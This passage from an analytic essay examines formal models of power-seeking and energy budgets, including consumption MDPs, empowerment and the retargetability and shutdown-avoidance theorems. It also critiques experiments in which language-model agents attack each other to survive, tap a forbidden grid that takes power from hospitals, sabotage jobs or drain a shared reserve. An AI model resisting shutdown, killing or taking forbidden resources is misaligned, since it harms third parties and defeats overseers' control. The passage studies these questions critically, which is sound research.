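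The commenter answered that comparing complete plans misses the point. One plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. To set aside both of Gallow's effects, the commenter suggested making everything predictable and giving Sia the same number of actions either way.

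Under Gallow's assumptions, improving technology then has no advantage, because each sequence of actions has its own independent value. It does have an advantage if similar worlds have similar values, because Sia then cares about the state she reaches, and larger changes let her reach better states. So the disagreement is largely about whether the values of different worlds should be independent. Thorstad takes Gallow's result to show that nobody can establish harmful power-seeking without substantive assumptions about the agents.

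### Birthday candles

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if they require no sacrifice, but no one concludes that superintelligent machines will pursue them.

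Tarsney replies that his first two results are elementary but not tautologies, and that his definitions of power, unlike the power Gallow describes, don't depend on the agent's particular ends. He says the results should be taken seriously because they cover more specific goals, such as survival and information, and because they imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

The charge has some force against inclusion. Inclusion holds exactly when no agent would lose, so the theorem adds only that some agents would gain. Even a free candle that you can leave in a drawer satisfies inclusion. It doesn't satisfy interiority, since most goals have nothing to do with candles. Interiority also has the nontrivial consequence that every agent with a goal will run some risk to get the resource, as with the battery that might jam the lamp. Few real resources are likely to meet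 this condition, as Tarsney acknowledges when he writes that most choices involve trade-offs.

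## Energy budgets that can run out

Tarsney lists energy among the resources that would help with nearly any goal. In his decision trees and in the Regional Allocation Model, an agent may have too little energy to do what it wants, but running out is not a failure in itself. Engineers who plan routes for drones and electric cars are stricter and require that the battery never run out, whatever the vehicle's task.

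Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, built this rule into a model. A *consumption Markov decision process* adds three things to an ordinary one. Each action $a$ in state $s$ consumes $C(s,a)$ units of energy, a whole number that is never negative. The agent can hold at most $cap$ units. Some states are *reload states*, where the battery fills up completely before the agent's next action. If the agent has $\ell$ units, its level after the action is

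$$\ell' = \begin{cases} cap - C(s,a) & \text{if } s \text{ is a reload state,} \\ \ell - C(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A strategy is *safe* from a given starting energy level if no possible run, however improbable, takes the level below zero. The safe strategies make up the feasible set.

### The least safe starting level

Suppose an agent is on a line of cells numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a charger in cell 0. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and either action uses one unit of energy. How much energy does it need in each cell to have a safe strategy?

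Blahoudek and colleagues compute this level, $L(s)$, as follows:

1. Set $L(s) = \infty$ for every state.
2. Update every state by the rule
$$L(s) \leftarrow \min_a \Big( C(s,a) + \max_{s'} \hat L(s') \Big),$$
where $s'$ ranges over all the states that the action might lead to, and $\hat L(s')$ is 0 for reload states and $L(s')$ for the rest. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. If some reload state has $L(s) > cap$, a full battery can't guarantee that the agent gets from there to its next recharge. Strike that state off the list of reload states and start again.
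4. When there is nothing left to strike off, any state with $L(s) > cap$ has no safe starting level.

For the first four cells beyond the charger, the updates give:

| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The agent needs one unit for each cell between it and the charger. If the battery holds only three units, cell 4 has no safe level. (The published algorithm would return 1 for the charger itself. This looks like a slip, since an agent that starts there recharges before its first move and can start with nothing.)

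Step 3 matters on a one-way street. If a car can't wait at a charging station and the next station is too far away, stopping there only delays the breakdown. Removing that station may make others useless too, so the calculation has to start again.

The rule depends only on the worst outcome of each action, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose a move towards the charger fails one time in a thousand and leaves the agent where it was. The move could fail any number of times in a row, so no starting energy level is safe outside cell 0, and a safe agent never leaves the charger. To get useful answers, a modeller has to limit how much bad luck the rule covers.

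Chance can also help the agent. In an example by Blahoudek and colleagues, an agent that can store 20 units of energy has two choices. It can use two units to reach a charger, or five on a gamble that takes it to its target half the time. It gambles only when it has at least ten units, so that it can still reach the charger if it loses, and otherwise it recharges. With this strategy, an agent that starts with at least two units never runs out, and it reaches the target with probability 1 because it can always recharge and try again. If an opponent chose the outcome of the gamble, the agent might never reach the target.

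The best action at the junction depends on the energy level, but the agent only needs to remember a threshold, which keeps the calculation manageable. Blahoudek and colleagues modelled an electric car in Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, with real charging stations and three possible amounts of energy the car could use on each stretch of road. Their model has 7,378 states, but would need 527,475 for a capacity of 95 if the energy level were part of the state, as it was in our resource pool model.

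### A bigger battery or another charger

A return trip to a cell at distance $d$ uses $d$ units each way, so it needs a capacity of $2d$. With ten units, the agent can safely visit cell 5 but no further. It could light a lamp in cell 10 if it didn't have to come back. The rule against running out therefore halves its range. The designer imposes this rule, so the model doesn't show that an agent would choose to survive if nobody required it to.

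Under free storage, an agent can save any number of units for a distant project. Here, an agent that comes back to the charger with seven units out of ten gains only three, even if the charger is connected to a power station. More energy at the charger is worthless to it. To go further, it needs a bigger battery or another charger:

| Capacity | Chargers in | Farthest cell it can safely visit |
|---|---|---|
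| 10 | cell 0 | 5 |
| 11 | cell 0 | 5 |
| 12 | cell 0 | 6 |
| 10 | cells 0 and 11 | 5 |
| 11 | cells 0 and 11 | 16 |
| 32 | cell 0 | 16 |

With one charger, increasing the agent's energy capacity from ten units to eleven is useless, as is adding a second charger in cell 11 while capacity stays at ten. Making both changes more than triples the agent's range, so the value of one resource can depend heavily on whether the agent already has another.

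A bigger battery, like a larger resource pool, can't remove a safe strategy as long as the extra capacity adds no weight. If a 20-unit battery is so heavy that each move uses two units, the agent still can't get past cell 5.

The model fixes the battery's capacity and the chargers, so the agent can't seek more of either. A modeller could make the battery's size part of the state and add an action that installs a larger one. An agent with a job in cell 16 would then have a reason to take that action, but an agent with a job in cell 5 would not. Having such a reason does not amount to wanting unlimited energy, but it could still lead to large-scale acquisition, since an agent whose goal required visiting every cell of a very long line would want a great many chargers.

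The result also depends on the battery having limited capacity. Blahoudek and colleagues compare their model with older *energy models*, in which each action raises or lowers the agent's energy level. The basic version has no upper limit on that level, so stockpiling can be worthwhile again.

### Budgets that hold on average

A *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, also limits an agent's resource use, but only on average. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a version in which the agent minimises one expected cost while keeping a second below a threshold. The two kinds of model share the abbreviation CMDP, but a strategy may be feasible in one and not the other.

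Suppose the agent earns a reward for each day on which it lights a lamp in cell 8 and comes home. The trip takes 16 moves, and its budget is ten moves a day on average. It can make the trip with probability $10/16$ each day and otherwise stay at the charger. Its expected number of moves is then

$$\tfrac{10}{16} \times 16 + \tfrac{6}{16} \times 0 = 10,$$

so the constrained model allows this strategy, and no other strategy within the budget lights the lamp more often. With a battery of ten units, the consumption model forbids it. On five days out of eight the agent sets off, reaches the lamp with two units left, and stops for good in cell 6 on the way back.

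The best strategy here is random, as is typical in constrained problems. A modeller can describe each strategy by a version of Turner and colleagues' visit distributions that also counts the actions taken in each state. Both the reward and the budget are weighted sums of these counts, so the modeller can find the best strategy by solving a linear program. The budget can rule out the best non-random strategy and leave a mixture of two others as the optimum. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses the same method for budgets on long-run average costs.

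The choice of limit also changes how much the agent wants more energy. With an average budget, each further unit raises the probability of lighting the lamp by $1/16$, until the budget reaches 16. With a battery of ten units, the next five units of capacity don't help with this job, and the sixth lets the agent light the lamp every day. An average limit suits an electricity bill, where low use on one day can offset high use on another, but it doesn't suit a single battery, because energy saved on one run can't be used on another.

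### Options as the goal

So far, energy has been useful because of what it lets an agent do. Some researchers instead make the range of futures available to the agent its goal. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces this idea to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim that he would always act to increase the total number of choices.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, argue that sugar is useful to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person for the same reason, which is that they give more options. They wanted a measure that would apply to any organism without reference to a particular task. Their measure is *empowerment*, which Turner and colleagues compared with POWER. In general, it is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

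$$\mathcal E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, o_n).$$

Here $o_n$ is what the agent senses after $n$ actions, $I$ is the mutual information between the actions and that reading, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of $n$ actions. If each sequence always leads to the same reading, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, in bits if the base is 2. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses, so a switch for a lamp that the agent can never see adds nothing to its empowerment.

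Suppose the agent on the line of cells is far from either end, senses only its position, and looks three steps ahead. With three units of energy, it can finish in any of seven cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 7$, about 2.8 bits. With one unit, it can finish in only three cells, which gives about 1.6 bits, and with none, its empowerment is zero. A fourth unit doesn't increase its empowerment, because the agent can't use it within three steps.

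This short horizon can cause the agent to run out of energy. An agent in cell 4 with four units has just enough to reach the charger. Its rule is to move to whichever neighbouring state has the highest empowerment. If it steps towards the charger, it will have three units in cell 3 and can finish in any of cells 0 to 6. If it steps away, it will have three units in cell 5 and can finish in any of cells 2 to 8. Both moves give seven options, so they tie, even though the agent can never recharge after stepping away. If it looked four steps ahead and could also sense its battery level, it would prefer to step towards the charger, which would give eight distinguishable results instead of seven because it could recharge and set off again.

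### Agents that try to keep moving

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a goal that looks further ahead. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. It maximises

$$V(s) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\Big],$$

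where $H(A \mid s_t)$ is the entropy of its choice of action, which measures how unpredictable the choice is, and $H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the entropy of the next state. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write $\gamma$ for the discount factor $\delta$.)

The agent gets no reward for eating or staying alive. But when its energy reaches zero, the only action left is to stay where it is, so all future entropy is zero and the state has no value. The agent therefore looks for food so it can keep acting in varied ways.

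In the main energy experiment, the occupancy agent moves around four connected rooms of 25 cells each, with food in one corner of every room. It has up to nine actions (eight directions and staying put), and every step uses one unit of energy. The battery holds 100 units, and a step at a food source adds ten. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ and ran episodes of 50,000 steps. They compared the occupancy agent with one that moves at random and with one that earns a reward for staying alive and a tiny bonus for food. To vary the reward-seeker's behaviour, they made it pick a random action 45 percent of the time, the level at which it still survived as long as the occupancy agent.

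The occupancy agent stored enough energy to explore all four rooms, and it visited every cell unless food sources gave very little energy. When its energy was low, it headed for food with almost no variation. The reward-seeker spent most of its time near one food source, and the random agent died before it had explored much of the arena. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

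In another experiment relevant to whether such agents hoard, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues varied the size of the battery. The occupancy agent had to eat often with a small battery but could ignore food most of the time with a large one. Here a larger battery led to less gathering, because energy was useful to the agent only for moving around.

Another test added danger by having a cat chase a mouse that had to leave its home to find food. The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked capture when it was close to starving. Another test used a more complicated body, a simulated four-legged robot that started with 200 units of energy out of a possible 400. The robot walked straight to a food source that gave 25 units at a time, and only then began to wander.

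These agents are not safe in Blahoudek and colleagues' sense, because the optimal strategy gives every available action a positive probability, including fatal ones. For example, an agent that always has eight harmless actions and one fatal one, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\delta = 0.99$, picks the fatal one only about once in $10^{90}$ steps. But when death is many steps away and the agent could still turn back, it loses much less by making a careless move, so it makes such moves more often.

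The preference for survival also depends on how the modeller represents death. Suppose a dead agent kept nine actions that had no effect. With $\beta = 0$, choosing among them at random would give it the highest possible entropy at every step. The agent would have no reason to eat, and even some reason to starve, since a living agent has fewer than nine actions when it stands next to a wall. Empowerment doesn't have this problem, because actions without effects don't increase it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the preference also disappears if the score at each step is the entropy of the action minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. No state is then worth more than being dead, so the agent acts at random and soon dies.

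An agent of this kind may also give others more freedom. In an experiment without energy limits, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta = 0$ and nearly all the time with $\beta = 1$, because the pet's movements made the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent values only the unpredictability. It would do the same for a machine that moved at random, and would gain nothing by freeing a pet whose every move it could predict.

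## Agents that are trained rather than optimal

Most of the results so far concern agents that find the best strategy in their feasible set. Real systems search with heuristics and approximations, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that their model may have little bearing on which strategies such systems will find. They predict only that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful enough system that approximates one would very likely do the same, provided it could work out how. Turner and colleagues also proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies to future work.

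### A feasible plan that the agent never finds

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets utility 0.2 if it switches on a dim lamp beside it, and 1 if it lights a bright lamp in a locked room. The key to the room is in a safe with four buttons, which opens when the agent enters the right sequence of ten presses. Entering that sequence on the first attempt is a feasible strategy, and under every optimal strategy the agent opens the safe and takes the key.

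An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the code. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, so if it tries 10,000 at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of opening the safe. If it never opens the safe, it learns to switch on the dim lamp and leave the safe alone. An observer could easily mistake it for an agent that has no use for the key.

Now suppose the safe clicks after each correct button until the first mistake. The feasible set hasn't changed, but the agent can now work out the code one button at a time and needs at most 31 attempts. An agent that has read the code in a manual needs only one. What an agent can find therefore depends on its feedback, its number of attempts and what it already knows. The definition of the feasible set includes none of these.

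### Decision-makers that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable settings $\theta$, such as a reward function, and write $p(X \mid \theta)$ for the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The procedure is *retargetable* from a set $A$ to a set $B$ if some rearrangement of the settings turns every case where the agent favours $A$ into one where it favours $B$.

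Suppose $n$ different rearrangements each turn every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$ and that the procedure allows. Suppose also that no two of them ever produce the same setting. Then, among the permitted rearrangements of any setting $\theta$, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof extends the pairing argument for Markov decision processes by matching each setting that favours $A$ with $n$ settings that favour $B$, none of which is matched with any other setting that favours $A$.

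In a simplified Pac-Man, the agent can be caught by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If it maximises utility and prefers being caught, swapping the utility of being caught with that of the cherry or the apple makes it escape the ghost. So at least two thirds of the ways to rearrange the utilities among the three outcomes favour escape.

The same theorem can apply to an agent that doesn't maximise anything. Suppose an agent's only setting is a number from 1 to 6, and it runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and escapes otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number makes it escape instead, so it escapes under five of the six settings. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

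Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple and collects items, to connect this idea to the limits of search. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room, although leaving is feasible. Changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't redirect it, because it never receives those rewards.

They then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword. They argue that if it stays in the first room with a key, it must value the key more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave. The swap is unnecessary if both items have positive value, because the agent can finish with both, so an algorithm that finds the best outcome would leave anyway.

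Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because people want systems that they can direct to many tasks. That seems plausible for tasks, but the argument about survival also needs agents that can be retargeted from shutting down to staying on. A useful robot could lack that property. It could do whichever job its settings favour, and always shut down when someone presses a button. Its owner could redirect it from cleaning to cooking, but no setting would keep it on after the button is pressed. It may still be hard to train such a robot reliably, which the theorem doesn't address.

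### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) restricts the goals it considers to the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

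Now suppose a trained agent faces a situation it has never met, in which it can shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there. It collects the reward for shutdown only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times that room's reward, counting from the first visit. The first row below gives a goal that favours shutdown, and each of the others swaps the reward for shutdown with that of one room:

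| Reward for shutdown | Rewards for the three rooms | Value of shutdown | Value of the best room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2, 1, 0 | 30 | 20 | shut down |
| 2 | 30, 1, 0 | 2 | 300 | stay on |
| 1 | 2, 30, 0 | 1 | 300 | stay on |
| 0 | 2, 1, 30 | 0 | 300 | stay on |

The agent met none of these states in training, so all four goals fit its training equally well. Each goal that favours shutdown has three partners that don't, so at least three quarters of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With $n$ suitable places to stay, the proportion is at least $n/(n+1)$. It can be higher, for example when the four rewards are 10, 8, 5 and 1, because the agent then avoids shutdown however they are arranged.

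Krakovna and Kramar list their main assumptions. The agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, and the agent cares enough about the future. There are finitely many states and actions, the agent cannot return to any state it knows from training, and no reward is negative.

The last assumption matters a lot. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutdown gives the agent a return of at least −4, while staying in even the best room gives it at most −10, so it shuts down under every arrangement. Training doesn't rule out such goals, since they differ from the others only in states the agent never visited.

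Shutdown must also be new to the agent. If designers had shut it down during training and rewarded it for complying, its goal would have to fit that experience, and we could no longer swap the reward for shutdown freely. Such training would help only if the agent treated a later shutdown as the same kind of event. The new rooms must also have been out of reach during training, because an agent that valued one of them highly would otherwise have gone there.

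Picking a goal at random is harder to justify, because training methods probably favour some compatible goals over others, such as simpler ones. We can't infer from the theorem whether an agent with one of the favoured goals would avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar answer the objection that training shapes an agent's goals, but only by assuming that training doesn't affect the relevant preferences.

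### Language models in worlds of limited energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text, in a simulated world. The world resembles Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that forage on a grid.

The grid has 30 by 30 cells. Each agent has a position and an energy level, sees the cells around it, and keeps notes from its last three steps. Moving uses two units of energy, staying put uses one, and reproducing uses 150. A cell with an energy source yields 50. Agents can also send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt explains these rules but gives the agent no goal.

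In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. An agent that stayed put could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed the other immediately. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would soon kill it.

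| Model | Version | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Carried on through the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
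| Gemini 2.5 Flash | May 2025 | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Newer models have since replaced these, and the samples look small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when told it was playing a game. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which counts against Masumori and Ikegami's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of the default trials.

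They call the attacks evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but I don't think the experiment can establish that. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to survive, but it describes death and killing, lists each agent's age and descendants, and asks for the agent's "thoughts and feelings". A model that has learned to continue human stories could treat this as the start of a survival story. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" made little difference in preliminary tests, but the rest of the story remained in the prompt. A better test would keep the rules and call energy a score, with no mention of life or death.

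Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, in which people constantly make decisions with survival in mind. This explanation differs from instrumental convergence because the agents in the two-agent test had no goal that survival could help them achieve.

The treasure test does include one, but its results are ambiguous because an agent that expects the poison to kill it before it reaches the treasure has no reason to continue, even if it cares only about the treasure.

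*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links the risky actions a model takes under survival pressure to a self-preservation trait in the model. It reports that adjusting a "persona vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with that trait, changes how often the model takes those actions. This suggests that the wording of the prompt isn't the whole explanation, although the trait could still come from human stories.

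### Power that nobody needs

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) explicitly gave their agents the goal of surviving. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model each lose one unit of power per turn and must last 13 turns. An agent can go to a shared battery and draw up to five units per turn, transfer power to another agent, or tap an electricity grid for ten units. It can also talk, wait and move between rooms. The prompt forbids tapping the grid because that takes power from hospitals and homes.

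The study tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In the scarcest setting, all four agents can survive without the grid if each draws 2.5 units from the battery. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never drew from the grid, but agents that behaved this way missed this plan and survived only about half the time at best.

Qwen2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run in the scarcest setting. It still tapped the grid 19.7 times in the richest setting, where agents start with enough power to survive without collecting any. Those taps collected 197 units for a group that needs at most 52. The extra power made no difference to survival, so survival can't explain why the model collected it.

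Changing the text that Qwen2.5 72B read had a large effect. With moral and emotional instructions in the prompt, it tapped the grid 20.8 times per run in the scarcest setting. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried a simulated guilt level that rises after each violation and, once high enough, adds a sentence about feeling guilty to the text the agent reads. This reduced the average to 6.9, and keeping a record of past guilt reduced it to 3.9. The power rules and the allowed actions were the same throughout, so 31.3 should not be treated as a measure of the model's preference for power.

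### One sentence about whose energy counts

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use energy. Five agents choose each day whether to answer an exam question, donate energy or do nothing. Correct answers earn 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty, and agents that answer the same question correctly split the reward. Producing $T$ tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, uses

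$$0.015 \times T \times \sqrt{S}$$

units, where $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. An agent with no energy is switched off until another agent donates some.

The agents ran on five small open models: Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Every agent was prompted to stay active and, depending on the condition, to maximise either its own energy or the group's total. Each condition had five runs of 30 days.

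With the selfish goal, no model donated. The three smallest models stayed active throughout, and the two largest ran out of energy in every run. With the group goal, Gemma4-E4B spent 29 percent of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the larger models, and ran out of energy itself in two of five runs. A survival instinct that overrode other goals would not produce this pattern.

The donations didn't serve the group well either. Under the group goal, Qwen3.5-9B earned only about 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so keeping it active reduced the total that the agents were supposed to maximise. The agents chose a plan that sounded cooperative even though a better one was feasible.

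Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend ten units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only with the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up a day and some energy without giving the saboteur anything, so a perfectly selfish maximiser would normally have avoided it too.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a longer trial in which six agents with no assigned task had to keep themselves running on an energy budget for about twelve weeks. The agents sometimes saved energy or waited, but people repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. The paper presents the trial as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

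### Taking more than an optimal agent would

Imperfect search can also make an agent take too much. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that replenishes itself. If it holds $S$ kilowatt-hours and has capacity $K$, it gains

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

per day, where $r$ is its rate of renewal. The gain is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full. Heavy use can also reduce its capacity.

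Each agent needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night and has a surplus of 7.25 by day. It can store the surplus in its own battery or contribute it to the reserve. At night it can switch off some of its demand and request energy from the reserve, and the utility grid supplies the rest. The prompt tells each agent to maintain its own electricity service, and warns that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what is available later. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how long the run will last.

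Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. When the reserve could replace at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept it healthy. In the scarcest condition, it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, and all three models drained it. Over the 24 rounds, the reserve ended the night 39 to 58 percent below the half-full level on average, depending on the model.

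Preventing this would only have required making up a shortfall of 1.83 kilowatt-hours per night, less than half a kilowatt-hour for each agent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a planner acting for the whole group would keep the reserve at least half full, and so would even agents that each looked after only their own service. The language models took more than the planner or these self-interested agents would have, and had less energy later as a result.

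So we can't infer from a drained reserve that an agent was pursuing power skilfully. The agents' behaviour resembled that of selfish optimisers with a discount factor of about 0.90, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret as short-sightedness. But a discount factor of 0.90 also describes a patient agent that expects a 10 percent chance of the run ending after each round. The agents didn't know how long the run would last, so draining the reserve may have been reasonable. Telling them that the run would almost certainly continue would help distinguish the two explanations.
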